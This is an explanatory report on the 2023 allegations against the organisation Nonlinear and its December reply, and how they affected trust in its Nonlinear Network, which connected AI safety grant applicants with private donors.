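# How the 2023 Nonlinear controversy affected the Nonlinear Network

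## What the Nonlinear Network was and how far it was trusted at its launch

The Nonlinear Network connected people seeking money for AI safety work with private donors. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and a handful of philanthropic funds pay for much of it. The organisation Nonlinear opened the Network in April 2023. Applicants filled in one form, which Nonlinear passed to dozens of donors, who decided for themselves what to fund. Less than five months after the launch, Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, published allegations by two former workers about how Nonlinear had treated them. Nonlinear disputed the allegations at length that December. Trust in the Network was already uneven before the allegations were published.

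### Nonlinear and its money

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021, at first under the name the Nonlinear Fund. Woods had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, and a vaccination charity in India. Spartz had founded the digital media company Dose. Woods described their plan in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (2021). They would use a spreadsheet to collect ideas for making AI safer, score them, look hard for flaws, and then pay people to carry out the ideas that held up. A panel of advisers would look for hidden dangers. Readers asked how two founders with no technical background in AI safety would judge such projects, and whether a clumsy newcomer might damage the reputations of others in the field. Woods replied that Nonlinear would keep to non-technical work for now and would be slow to launch anything that experts doubted. She had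 dropped a project the year before because experts doubted it.

In March 2021 a single donor, whom Woods did not name, was funding everything. The largest grant on record came a year later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which mainly distributes the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, lists $599,000 for Nonlinear's general support, the third-largest sum on that round's published list. An asterisk marks any grant that a recommender publicly objected to, and Nonlinear's has none. This is some evidence of good standing in the first half of 2022, but the process favours projects that at least one recommender is keen on, so it does not measure the five recommenders' average opinion.

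The EA Forum's *Nonlinear* wiki entry also lists $250,000 from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the crypto exchange FTX. The entry's edit history dates the figure to July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed. It is less clear whether Nonlinear kept the money. That November, Drew Spartz, a core staff member at Nonlinear, still counted the Future Fund among its sources of income in the comments on Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022), *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*. But three weeks later, an intern wrote that Nonlinear had lost $250,000 in Future Fund money.

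Emerson Spartz also gave six figures a year, according to Drew Spartz. Elsewhere in the comments on *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, Nonlinear said his share was less than 10 per cent of its funds. Both statements can be true only if Nonlinear had taken in more than $1 million by then. His gifts and the two institutional grants need not add up to that much, so other private donors must have contributed as well.

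Nearly all of the public argument about Nonlinear took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum is the main meeting place of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Both sites let people write under pseudonyms and let readers vote posts and comments up or down. Nonlinear advertised the Network on both, so applicants and donors saw the offer on the same sites where other people were discussing Nonlinear's reputation.

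### From emergency grants to a shared database

When FTX failed in November 2022, people who were counting on Future Fund grants had no income. Within days, Woods and colleagues offered them bridge grants of under $10,000, with an application form that took less than ten minutes. Nonlinear had a small budget for this and asked other donors to help. The blogger Scott Alexander put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen donors.

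Nonlinear then set up the process that became the model for the Network. It created a shared chat workspace and put every application whose author consented into an online database that about 30 donors could read. The donors compared notes on applicants. Some, including Alexander, looked at Nonlinear's recommendations and then left the decision to Nonlinear, while others decided for themselves. By early December, according to the intern Minh Nguyen, about 40 people had applied and Nonlinear had approved roughly ten of the most urgent requests. The donors and Nonlinear together eventually gave out about $500,000.

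Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications had "possibly" led to four times as many people getting money and ten times as much in donations. That implies Nonlinear would have given away around $50,000 on its own. This is plausible for an organisation with a small budget making grants of less than $10,000 each, but Nonlinear did not publish the calculation, and nobody can know what the other donors would have done with their money during a crisis that was widely discussed on the forums. The conditions were also more favourable than in an ordinary funding round, because many of the applicants had already passed the Future Fund's selection and everyone involved could see that they needed help quickly.

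### The first round

On 12 April 2023 Nonlinear announced the Network on LessWrong. *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (KatSpartz, Spartz and Spartz, 2023) described how funders and applicants struggled to find each other (Woods posted as KatSpartz). Nonlinear had spoken to dozens of people who earn to give, meaning they work to donate a large part of their pay. Many of them wanted to fund AI safety but did not know where to find projects. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and many gave up before they had started.

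Applicants filled in one form or pasted in an application they were already sending to another funder. Research, forecasting and efforts to bring more people into the field all qualified. Applicants could request anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. Nonlinear moved the deadline from 17 May to 24 May to accommodate the submission date of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Donors applied separately to join the round, also by 24 May. Nonlinear promised each of them access to a database of applications that fitted their interests, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. A donor who liked a project could write to the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help coordinate. Nobody had to send rejections, which Nonlinear advertised as sparing donors an awkward task and preventing applicants from pestering them.

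The LessWrong version of the announcement puts the number of donors at about 30 and the EA Forum version at about 50, presumably because more had joined in between. Both are Nonlinear's own counts of donors who would receive applications, whether or not they went on to fund any. Nonlinear gave no totals for applications, grants or dollars in either version or in its replies underneath. A summary of a talk that Woods gave for the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, calls the first round successful and mentions plans for more, but gives no figures. It also mistakenly credits the Network to the Foresight Institute.

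Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company with a sister platform for grants called Manifund, published notes of an interview with one applicant, Gabe Mukobi, who was starting a master's degree at Stanford and had founded a student group on AI safety there. He already had a grant for the group from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, but had never applied for research money. The Network appealed to him because the form looked simple, the deadline fell when he needed funds, and he hoped to meet a wider range of funders than the few large ones. He had also just passed the form on to his own community and thought he ought to try it himself. He spent about 20 hours planning the project and less than one on the budget.

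Mukobi got a grant through Manifund but left it unspent because a university lab he was working with paid for the project instead. Manifold's questions about the Network suggest that Manifold found him there. If so, the Network did what Nonlinear had built it to do, even if the work would have gone ahead anyway. Nonlinear's reputation does not come up in the interview notes. His reasons were practical, and other applicants may well have thought the same way, though one interview cannot establish that.

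### What users had to trust Nonlinear with

Nonlinear was the intermediary between applicants and donors, who could not see each other. It did not decide who got money, and it pointed this out when people questioned its reputation. Applicants submitted a research plan and a budget, and relied on Nonlinear to forward them to every donor who might be interested. Nonlinear judged which donors were relevant and controlled who could join as a donor, and therefore who could read the applications. In the launch post, it named no members of the Network and set no rule about what they could do with unpublished ideas or personal details.

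An applicant who heard nothing back could not tell whether 30 donors had read the proposal and passed on it, or whether Nonlinear had left it out or filed it under a heading that nobody opened. In an ordinary grant round, a rejection letter at least proves that someone received the application, but the Network had done away with rejection letters. Users could not have checked whether Nonlinear was holding applications back, though none of the critics at the launch accused it of doing so.

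Donors risked less by trusting Nonlinear. They needed the database to be complete and the sorting to be fair, but they could question applicants themselves before giving any money. However, several donors to the Emergency Fund had preferred to let Nonlinear choose for them. If the Network's donors did the same, Nonlinear had more influence over who got funded than its description of itself as a go-between suggests.

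It is also uncertain whether any of the money passed through Nonlinear. A donor who contacted an applicant directly could presumably pay them directly, and Nonlinear did not present itself as holding funds for the Network. But it did not explain in the launch post how payments would be made, and its offer to "help coordinate" could have meant only making an introduction or something more involved.

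Nonlinear also did not promise to vet the projects, so an application's presence in the database did not show donors that anyone had checked it. An EA Forum reader worried that the LTFF might reject a project because it could do serious harm, while some donor in a large network might fund it. Nonlinear answered that these donors were giving money away in any case and that forum readers would harshly criticize a bad idea. It added that the LTFF also made mistakes and that it was far more worried about excessive caution in AI safety. Woods had taken a very different position in 2021, when experts' doubts were enough to stop a project even though their arguments had not convinced her.

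Applicants had little to lose if the Network failed them, because they could apply elsewhere at the same time. Nonlinear advised an undergraduate who asked about the Network to try the LTFF too. The exception was confidentiality, since applicants could not make an idea private again after 50 strangers had read it.

### The launch comments

Readers on the EA Forum mostly argued about the Network's design. One asked whether every donor would hold back, expecting another to pay. On LessWrong, one reader called the Network a good idea but said that, given discussions on the EA Forum, they would not trust Nonlinear to run it.

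Those discussions had begun five months earlier under the announcement of the Emergency Fund. An anonymous account passed on second-hand claims that Nonlinear mistreated staff and interns, and later added that this was, strictly speaking, gossip without hard evidence. Woods denied the claims and offered to show bank records and recorded interviews to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement. Two current interns and a former colleague of hers defended Nonlinear or its founders. The anonymous writer would not have applied to Nonlinear for emergency money but thought that others still reasonably might, so even this critic treated Nonlinear's conduct as an employer as partly separate from whether to apply.

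The LessWrong critic also cited a 0 per cent approval rating for the chief executive of Dose on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Nonlinear replied that the rating was for Emerson Spartz's successor, since Spartz had left in early 2017. It also said that EA Forum moderators had banned two users over about eight sockpuppets (extra accounts one person uses to pose as several people), which might have made a few people's opinion look widely shared. It argued that none of this should matter anyway, because it was only connecting applicants with funders.

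The point about sockpuppets was largely correct. The moderators had banned eight accounts that one person used to vote down Nonlinear's posts and vote up criticism of it. Separately, they suspended the user who had posted the Glassdoor reviews for voting twice on the same items. The vote totals in the earlier thread are therefore a poor measure of opinion, though this has no bearing on whether the claims were true. The critic accepted the corrections and edited the comment to describe the criticisms as "reduced but not eliminated".

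In the argument that followed about the remaining reviews, Nonlinear correctly calculated that the 27 overall scores from Spartz's years at Dose averaged 3.9 out of 5, compared with a site average of 3.3 to 3.5 that it had found in a quick search. Another reader suspected, without much confidence, that Dose's management had commissioned the most glowing reviews, in which case the average would mean very little. Reviews of a media company from six years earlier are weak evidence about how its founder would handle grant applications.

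A second sceptic, who came closer to the real issue, wanted to apply for funding but could not tell whether the accusations against Nonlinear were credible, and did not want to have to worry about it. This reader asked how Nonlinear planned to remove itself from the process, and suggested an open-source application tool that would give Nonlinear no power over who could apply to whom. The reader considered a promise of honesty worthless so soon after FTX. The sceptic had found a gap in Nonlinear's defence, because an organisation that makes no funding decisions can still favour or harm applicants through what it forwards and how it sorts applications. A receipt showing which donors had access to an application would have partly met this concern. In the comments on *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application*, Nonlinear replied about sockpuppets and Glassdoor but did not take up the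 sceptic's suggestion.

A volunteer from the summer of 2021 also defended Nonlinear there, describing the team as capable. One reader commented that this was reassuring but, after hearing "more negative things", edited the comment to advise others to break off contact unless reliable evidence showed that Nonlinear deserved trust. The edit is undated and may have been made after September 2023, so it can't be used as evidence about the launch.

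The comments show that some people distrusted Nonlinear before the allegations of September 2023, and that this distrust had already spread from the Emergency Fund to the Network. They don't show how common it was. Only a few people raised the matter, and the comments don't include those who read the earlier thread and decided not to apply without commenting, or those who applied without hesitation. Meanwhile, by Nonlinear's own count, its list of donors was growing.

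## The September 2023 allegations and Nonlinear's December reply

Ben Pace started looking into Nonlinear about a month before the Network opened. He managed the Lightcone Offices, a Berkeley workspace for people in effective altruism and AI safety, which Kat Woods and Drew Spartz visited for a week in March 2023. The references Woods gave had been positive, but Pace had also heard a strongly negative report. After the visit began, someone in the office told him that two former Nonlinear workers had terrible experiences there and were afraid to talk. Pace wanted to post a one-paragraph warning in the office chat, but his informant objected that this could lead to reprisals against the two workers. Pace did not post the warning, and six months later he published a post about Nonlinear of more than 10,000 words.

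### How Pace worked

In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) estimated that he had spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation. A week later he put the total at about 320 hours. He interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear, read documents, and spoke to Woods and the Spartz brothers for about three hours. He promised $5,000 of his own money to each of the two former workers, whom he called Alice and Chloe.

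Pace began by warning readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. He asked them to consider how bad they would expect the worst credible material to be, and to change their minds only to the extent that his findings were better or worse. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because nobody had searched other organisations in the same way. Nonlinear illustrated the problem in December with a mock exposé of Pace built from anonymous complaints, then told readers that it was unfair to him and that they should not change their minds much because of it.

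The two workers also influenced what Pace published. By his account, they feared that a weak post would change nothing and leave them exposed, so they wanted accusations strong enough that readers would not ignore them. Pace recognised that working to this standard could bias him towards a strong case against Nonlinear.

Nonlinear received a summary of about 2,000 words four or five days before publication, talked to Pace about 60 hours before, and saw the draft only on the day the post went up. Emerson Spartz asked for a week to assemble evidence and threatened to sue for libel if Pace published the post as it stood, but Pace went ahead. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued that the sources feared retaliation and that a week's delay would add about 40 hours of work. Pace added that most of what Nonlinear offered to show him concerned Alice's truthfulness,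 but that much of his evidence did not come from her.

Spencer Greenberg, an informal and unpaid adviser to Nonlinear, had read a nearly final draft the day before and found what he considered serious errors. He would have given Nonlinear one week to respond and then published regardless. That seems the better policy, because Nonlinear already knew who had complained and roughly what they had said, so a fixed deadline would have added little to the danger the complainants faced. Habryka later conceded it was "pretty plausible" that the post should have been delayed.

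### The allegations and the answers

Nonlinear replied on 12 December 2023 with a long post and an appendix of about 200 pages that contained contracts, screenshots and payment records, among other material. It denied most of the allegations and attributed the complaints largely to the former employees' mental health.

The pay dispute is mostly about how to value what Nonlinear provided. Chloe received $1,000 a month, with her rent, food and travel covered. She told Pace that she and Nonlinear had verbally agreed on a package worth about $75,000 a year, and she did not believe she had received that much. Nonlinear produced a written contract and said it had recordings of her job interviews. It estimated the package at about $70,000, most of it travel and living costs, but said it had never planned for the package to total a particular amount. Alice said she had no salary for five months,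 then about $1,000 a month, then a final payment of roughly $6,000. Nonlinear replied that it had also covered her living costs and later let her set her own pay, which she put at $72,000 a year. Pace did not accuse Nonlinear of withholding a large amount of promised salary.

Alice and Chloe lived and travelled with the founders, and said that this left them isolated and financially dependent. Nonlinear said that Alice lived and worked elsewhere for two of her four months as an employee, and that Chloe's boyfriend stayed with the group for two of her five. In a table, Nonlinear dismissed the claim that it had told Alice not to see her family as "bizarre" and false. But in the appendix, it said it had advised her to postpone a family visit so that she could spend time with guests from effective altruism. It said this happened once and that it encouraged her to see her family at other times.

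Both women said they feared retaliation. Pace published a message in which Woods told Alice that "your career in EA would be over with a few DMs" if Woods treated Alice the way Alice was treating her. Nonlinear said that Alice had been spreading damaging falsehoods for months and that the message was a warning that Woods would have to tell her own side. It pointed out that a year and a half had passed without any of the reprisals the women feared, such as lawsuits or hired stalkers.

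Pace summed up his view in four probabilities:

- 95 per cent that Emerson Spartz uses more vicious and adversarial tactics in conflicts than 99 per cent of people active in effective altruism and AI safety.
- 85 per cent that Alice and Chloe depended on their bosses more than employees do at any other organisation he knew of in the field, apart from some FTX staff.
- 90 per cent that both took physical and legal risks they strongly regretted, suffered emotionally, ended up financially worse off, gained almost nothing professionally and needed several months to recover.
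- 85 per cent that both had credible reason to fear retaliation, far more than at any other organisation in the field.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The 90 per cent covers several claims about two people, all of which have to be true. Nonlinear disputed at least one, saying it set aside a quarter of Chloe's paid time for professional development. Three of the four also involve comparing Nonlinear with the rest of the field, which Pace had not investigated.

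The facts are fairly secure where the two sides agree. Both accept that Chloe's cash pay was $1,000 a month, that the staff lived with their employers, and that Woods sent the message about Alice's career. They also agree that Nonlinear offered Alice help with housing on a condition, though Pace quoted the condition as not saying bad things about Nonlinear and Nonlinear remembered it as not telling lies. Documents can settle some narrower disputes. Alice had said that nobody would fetch her vegan food when she was ill, and Pace printed this alongside Nonlinear's denial. Woods's screenshots show that she offered to cook food from the house and later bought some, but also that Alice repeatedly asked for a meal that nobody went to get.

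Neither side's evidence can show how typical these experiences were. Nonlinear stressed that only two of its 21 employees had complained. Pace had counted about four remote interns, one remote employee and the two complainants, who were the only ones working in person. Nonlinear presumably included people Pace did not know about or did not count as staff, but neither figure is much evidence of how Nonlinear treated people who dealt with it at a distance, as the Network's applicants did.

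Nonlinear's reply also needs careful reading because it put some paraphrases in quotation marks. Pace said many of the words attributed to him were not his. Woods apologised for the confusion and moved a note about the practice to the top of the appendix. Ozy Brennan read the whole reply and every appendix and wrote a third-party summary, which was useful because few people were likely to check hundreds of pages themselves.

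### Could Nonlinear be trusted with money?

Pace discussed donors' money separately from the four probabilities, in a short passage on Nonlinear's attitude to law and business. He said he had not found time to write much on the subject and would give his impressions. If he gave Nonlinear money for any project, "including for regranting", he would think it quite plausible (above 20 per cent) that Nonlinear would spend it on something else. Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that passes it on to recipients it chooses. Pace said that anyone who had already funded Nonlinear should want to see receipts, or at least that he would in their place. He would also worry about any project that relied on Nonlinear's accounting or legal structure.

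Pace's 20 per cent figure is best read as a measure of his distrust, because he did not identify a single grant that Nonlinear had diverted. His evidence of poor bookkeeping was about staff pay. The money for Alice, Chloe, Woods and Drew Spartz came from Emerson Spartz personally, not from the non-profit. Pace could not establish when Alice's pay began, because the payments were hard to tell apart. These are good reasons to ask for receipts. But if Emerson Spartz was paying his staff himself, those costs were not coming out of donors' grants, and sloppy records of his private spending are only indirect evidence of how Nonlinear would handle other people's money.

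Nonlinear replied that, to the best of its knowledge, it had done all the accounting that the law and its work required, and that it had hired Chloe partly to do the accounting. That may be a fair answer to a complaint from Chloe, but a donor would want to know whether the accounts were sound, regardless of whose job they were. The main text of the reply did not address the 20 per cent estimate, and the payment records it described mostly covered payments to Alice.

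Nonlinear also corrected Pace's claim that Alice was the only person to go through its incubation programme, which helped people start new projects. It said that six others had done so, that all of them reported good experiences, and that Pace had spoken to none of them. Their accounts would be more relevant than the complaints of live-in staff to how Nonlinear treats outside projects, but they would be stronger evidence if someone other than Nonlinear had collected them.

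### The $240,000 budget

Alice's dispute with Nonlinear over a project budget comes closest to showing how Nonlinear handled a funder's money. According to Pace, she had stayed partly because she expected to become financially independent once her incubated project launched. The project had $100,000 from FTX. In her last month, Woods told her that the money would stay in Nonlinear's bank account and that she would have to ask for it. She quit and, at Nonlinear's request, gave up ownership of the incubated organisation.

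Nonlinear said there had never been a separate organisation to give up, and that Alice was the project manager of its Productivity Fund, which had about $240,000 that Woods had raised for Nonlinear. It cited minutes from April 2022 listing her in that role, and said it had never sent her the money or a grant agreement. It also alleged that she opened a separate bank account without telling anyone and tried to move the money, although it did not think she meant any harm. Woods did not know where Pace's figure of $100,000 had come from. During the call before publication, Nonlinear had put the sum at $250,000, which is also the size of its known grant from FTX's Future Fund, so the money was probably that grant.

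The most useful comment came from someone who runs *Asterisk*, a magazine with a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that holds a project's money and handles its administration while somebody else runs the project. The commenter reports to the sponsor's chief executive, keeps the magazine's funds in the sponsor's account and uses the sponsor's staff for accounting. Yet the commenter controls the magazine, which would keep its money if it became independent. Nonlinear had cited Alice's Nonlinear email address, expense claims and attendance at its weekly meetings as signs that the project was not hers, but all of these would be just as normal for the head of a sponsored project.

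The commenter also found an old page on Nonlinear's website that described Alice as an incubatee and as project manager of a different project, the Idea Market. Nonlinear said in the appendix that the Productivity Fund might have become independent within 6 to 18 months. Woods replied that the Idea Market was meant to help Alice decide which charity to start, and that Alice was never going to own it. She thought the minutes should settle the matter, and objected that Pace had never described the project as fiscally sponsored. The commenter was not convinced that the title of project manager proved anything, and concluded that there had been a serious failure to agree on expectations.

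That conclusion fits the documents better than either side's version. The title "project manager" suggests that Nonlinear kept the final say, but someone it publicly called an incubatee could reasonably have expected more control. Woods told Alice in writing that she could spend the money as she saw fit, but only within the scope of the original funding application. That would reassure a funder, and it counts against Pace's suspicion that Nonlinear would spend a grant on whatever it liked. However, Nonlinear let a new manager set her own salary from a $240,000 budget without first making clear to her whose budget it was. Nonlinear was careless about who was in charge of the money, but nothing in the dispute shows that it spent the money on the wrong thing.

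### The argument over the investigation

A week after Nonlinear's reply, TracingWoodgrains (2023) criticized Pace's methods in *Effective Aspersions*. The essay asked readers to imagine the *New York Times* spending months looking for everything bad about effective altruism, paying hostile sources, and presenting its main claims to the movement only a few days before publication. It argued that readers who would object to that should also object to what Pace had done. TracingWoodgrains held that an investigator who seeks only negative information and spends most of the time with one side cannot be searching fairly for the truth. The essay also listed claims by Pace that TracingWoodgrains considered unambiguously false and easily avoidable.

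Habryka answered that, as far as he knew, most of the claims on that list were correct. He called the essay premature and asked people to wait a week or two for Pace's response. Several readers noticed that he was asking for the same courtesy that Nonlinear had been refused in September. He acknowledged that his position looked at least somewhat contradictory and put off defending it until Pace had published. TracingWoodgrains replied that the argument about method would hold regardless of Pace's response. Habryka and TracingWoodgrains had written a hypothetical case together to put to journalists, and every journalist who answered disagreed with the decision not to wait.

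Pace said in his EA Forum comment history, *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, that he was checking the two or three claims in Nonlinear's reply that most contradicted his own. He hoped to publish the results before Christmas, or otherwise in the new year. Three months later a reader noted that he had not published them, and it seems he never did. Pace added a link to Nonlinear's reply at the top of *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, but the three edits he lists there all date from the week he published the post. Habryka's defence of the disputed claims therefore relies on evidence that Pace never set out in full. The criticism of the missing week is valid whether or not that evidence supports the claims, but a flawed procedure does not make the allegations false.

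### Do the allegations reach the Network?

Pace did not mention the Network in the body of his September post, nor did Nonlinear in the main text of its reply. But Pace had very probably been thinking about it. On 12 April 2023, the day Nonlinear announced the Network on LessWrong, he drafted a comment for a thread there about Nonlinear. He wrote that Nonlinear's work did not seem especially poor, but that it had once lost its non-profit status by failing to file basic paperwork. He added that he would worry about its part in running other prizes if it ever held the prize money itself. A confidant advised him to hold off until he had finished investigating. He never posted the comment, so applicants and donors did not see his warning during the Network's first round.

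The condition in that draft is right. If a donor found a project through the Network and paid the applicant directly, Nonlinear could not spend the money on something else. Pace's 20 per cent would apply if the donor sent the money through Nonlinear, or gave it money to distribute as it chose. Several donors to the Emergency Fund had let Nonlinear choose the recipients, so the second case was plausible, but the Network did not depend on donors doing this.

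Applicants had more reason to worry about the allegations of retaliation. Woods told Pace in March 2023 that she gave Alice bad references and advised people not to hire or fund her. If Woods believed that Alice was dishonest, she was entitled to warn people who asked. But a month later, her organisation began deciding which donors would see which applications. Someone who had fallen out with Nonlinear could reasonably wonder whether it would pass on their proposal, or what it would tell a donor who asked about them. Neither Pace nor the two women alleged that Nonlinear had used the Network to retaliate, and most applicants had never had dealings with Nonlinear that could lead to a falling-out.

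In his final recommendation, Pace said he would not work with Nonlinear again, and he urged professional communities to exclude it if they wanted people to be able to speak openly about bad experiences at work. This recommendation did not depend on how the Network handled money or applications, so anyone who followed it would avoid the Network too.

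## What funders, community bodies and readers said and did

Some people who advised funders knew about complaints against Nonlinear more than a year before Pace published them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people and organisations in the movement, heard many of these concerns from mid-2022 onwards and acted on some of them, but almost entirely in private.

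### Before the September post

The former staff who spoke to the team did not want Nonlinear to find out they had complained. This limited how much the team could learn about Nonlinear's side, although some team members talked to Kat Woods about related topics. The former staff would not allow some steps the team suggested, and the team thought some steps the former staff wanted were not feasible. They discussed a public post, but the former staff were unwilling to write one at the time.

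In November 2022 an anonymous account repeated accusations of mistreatment in the comments on *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*. A member of the Community Health team replied that people could contact the team about "concerns like this". One reader objected that this sounded as if nobody had reported the problems, when the reader understood, correctly, that somebody had. Another commenter had heard from at least one grantmaker at a major funder that people had reservations about Nonlinear, apparently in 2021. The grantmaker had still suggested meeting Woods, because Nonlinear was active in the area. This is hearsay about an unnamed person, but if it is accurate, some doubts about Nonlinear predate Alice and Chloe's complaints.

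In the last quarter of 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which pays for projects that support the effective altruism community, granted $73,000 to a hiring agency that Nonlinear was incubating, to cover 6 to 12 months of salary for three people. Catherine Low, who worked on the Community Health team and advised EAIF, knew about the complaints but decided not to recommend rejecting the application. The three founders did not work for Nonlinear and would not be living with Woods and Emerson Spartz, and Low had no concerns about them. She had heard only some of the allegations that Pace later published. She also could not tell EAIF anything that might identify a complainant or let Nonlinear guess that a complaint had affected the decision.

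She could make the grant conditional on a contract between the agency and Nonlinear that set out who controlled the money and the project, which Alice had complained was confusing. EAIF later confirmed that it would very probably not have asked for a contract without Low's advice.

EAIF also paid the agency directly, so the money never passed through Nonlinear. Low was pleased about this but had not requested it, so it is not evidence that her team distrusted Nonlinear with money. Paying the agency directly did protect the grant from the risk that Pace later raised about regranting.

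A co-founder of what appears to be the same agency later defended Nonlinear, saying that Woods had provided a little seed money, reviewed grant applications and told the founders that the agency was theirs to run, even when they disagreed with her. The co-founder had expected more help with legal matters, software and fundraising, and said that Nonlinear had provided no paperwork. The lack of paperwork is hard to reconcile with EAIF's condition, unless the co-founder meant the period before the grant. Still, this first-hand account from someone who ran an outside project with Nonlinear's help is more useful for judging the Network than another account of life in the founders' house. One reader replied that people who behave very badly usually treat others well. That is true, but Alice's dispute was also about an incubated project.

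The Community Health team restricted Nonlinear more openly in 2023, at least from Nonlinear's point of view. It did not let Nonlinear give talks about its work or host a recruiting table at that year's EA Global and EAGx events, the movement's main conferences. In February, Woods still ran a session on a personal topic at the Bay Area conference, and she and the Spartz brothers held a community office hour there. After that, the team did not allow Woods or Emerson Spartz to run any sessions. From May it considered barring them from attending, but planned to decide only if one of them applied.

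The team first described these restrictions publicly in September. Both it and Pace went public more than three months after the Network's first round closed, so the restrictions cannot have influenced most applicants or donors in that round. The team had also directed "various people" to the public accusations, but did not say whether any were donors. When it learned that Pace was working with the former staff on a post, it did less than it might otherwise have done.

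### The Community Health team's statements

After Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Low called its contents very troubling. Readers were arguing about whether Woods and Emerson Spartz had bad intentions, but Low thought that intentions might not matter much for some decisions. She thought people who incubate charities, advise inexperienced founders or work to influence funding decisions need particularly good judgement about how to run organisations, as well as good motives.

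This was the closest any official body came to judging work like the Network's. Low's standard covers anyone who influences funding, which would include Nonlinear even though it left the decisions to donors. But she did not mention the Network or say outright that Nonlinear had failed to meet the standard. She was waiting to see what evidence Nonlinear would produce.

Several readers thought the team had acted too late. One asked why it had not warned EAIF before the $73,000 grant, which EAIF's website listed as a grant to Nonlinear itself. Another called the grant "pretty shocking" if the listing was accurate. After EAIF explained who had received the money, one reader said this seemed much less of a problem. In a separate comment, a reader pointed out that the public accusations of November 2022 had left enough time to keep Nonlinear's founders off the programme in February. Even an office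 hour gives a speaker some status, because only people invited by the organisers can hold one. Another reader added that a video of Woods's talk was still prominent on the Centre for Effective Altruism's YouTube channel. This criticism is stronger than the one about EAIF, because Low could explain why confidentiality kept her from warning the fund, whereas organisers can leave somebody off a conference programme without giving a reason.

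Pace also criticized the team in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, his follow-up to the September post. Chana, a manager on the team, replied that it did not see pursuing justice as its mission and had never claimed to. It would sometimes protect people from bullies, but that was not its main goal. It might reject a step that a complainant wanted because it disagreed, lacked permission to ask for the other side's account, or thought the step would take too much time or carry too much legal risk. It rarely published its findings, partly because doing so takes so long. Chana said the team mostly worked by advising decision-makers, and used what it knew far more often than Pace had suggested.

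That defence works fairly well for EAIF, which had an adviser on the team and followed her advice. It works less well for the Network, because dozens of private donors made their own decisions and many would have had no reason to consult the team. The Network was also partly meant for newcomers to AI safety funding, who were the least likely to hear a private warning.

### Readers' reactions

By December, according to Nonlinear, the September post was among the most upvoted ever on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Some commenters wanted to hear Nonlinear's side first, including one who had found Woods's coaching helpful that year. Another commenter replied that Nonlinear had already had three hours to give its side. One reader did not want Nonlinear to close but was unsure that it should be invited to present at EA Global.

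The December reply changed some minds. One reader had thought Nonlinear was an unusual group that probably did some good, then decided after the September post that it was exploitative and probably did net harm. After the reply, this reader concluded that Nonlinear was probably not exploitative, had made some big mistakes, and was still likely to do good.

Woods saw a broader shift. On Facebook the next day, she wrote that about 75 per cent of people had upvoted the reply and took this as a sign that they had accepted the evidence. But people also upvote posts that they think others should read, and some of the voters may have sided with Nonlinear all along. A critic of her figure collected votes from the EA Forum, where readers can mark whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it is worth reading:

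| What the comment said about the December reply | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nonlinear's culture and its attacks on critics are worrying even if Pace's claims lack support | 78 | 31 |
| The reply makes Nonlinear look bad even if most of it is true | 68 | 24 |
| Pace could have checked his facts much better | 53 | 11 |
| Nonlinear has a better case than it first seemed, but Chloe's account is still credible | 34 | 4 |
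| The reply comes close to clearing Nonlinear of the main charges | 30 | 26 |
| Nonlinear made mistakes, but people vilified it unjustly | 14 | 13 |
| There is little reason to worry about Nonlinear any more | 9 | 15 |

Readers agreed far more that Pace had checked facts poorly than that Nonlinear was innocent. Many seem to have thought both that Pace had been careless and that Nonlinear was still worrying. The vote counts are only a rough guide, because the critic chose the comments after a quick skim, the same people could vote on all of them, and the critic could not rule out votes by Nonlinear's own staff.

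Much of the remaining distrust was about how Nonlinear argued. Some readers disliked how it rewrote its critics' claims before rebutting them, and how much it wrote about the two women themselves. A professional nanny who had also managed households was disappointed that one lesson Nonlinear drew was to hire only experienced assistants. She said experienced assistants would never have accepted travel as a large part of their pay. She did not think Nonlinear's founders were evil, and considered this a common mistake among employers.

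Nonlinear also said it would no longer live with employees or use the same pay arrangement, and that all staff would work remotely. These changes address the complaints about employment but not how Nonlinear would handle applications or donors' money, so they gave the Network's users little new reason to trust it.

Vipul Naik, a commenter on the EA Forum, found that the reply made many of the original claims look false or greatly exaggerated. But he argued that the delay of more than three months had probably damaged Nonlinear's reputation a lot. Nonlinear had known for some time roughly what its former workers were saying about it. If it had prepared its evidence in advance, it could have given Pace the documents without asking for a week, and published its own account sooner. Naik also suggested that Nonlinear could have shown that account privately to funders and grantees who had heard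 the accusations. He gave no example of a funder who had lost confidence during the delay, but his reasoning is plausible, because a donor who looked Nonlinear up in October 2023 would have found a long, detailed case against it and no comparable defence.

A comment under *Against Nonlinear*, a later critique, separated whether Nonlinear was a good employer from whether it did effective charitable work. Most reactions to the two posts were about Nonlinear as an employer. Donors to the Network needed to know whether Nonlinear would pass on applications fairly and completely, but hardly anyone discussed that.

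### What funders said

No donor or applicant is known to have said publicly whether the allegations changed how they used the Network. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Manifund and Scott Alexander are also not known to have made any statement about working with Nonlinear afterwards. Nonlinear quoted Alexander in its reply, but he was writing about accusations in a different case, so the quotations aren't evidence of his view of Nonlinear.

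One commenter on the December reply believed that Woods had mostly refuted the worst claims, but saw such serious red flags in how she responded that they wrote "I'd stop funding Nonlinear entirely". It is unclear whether the commenter had ever funded Nonlinear, and the remark may only have expressed strong disapproval.

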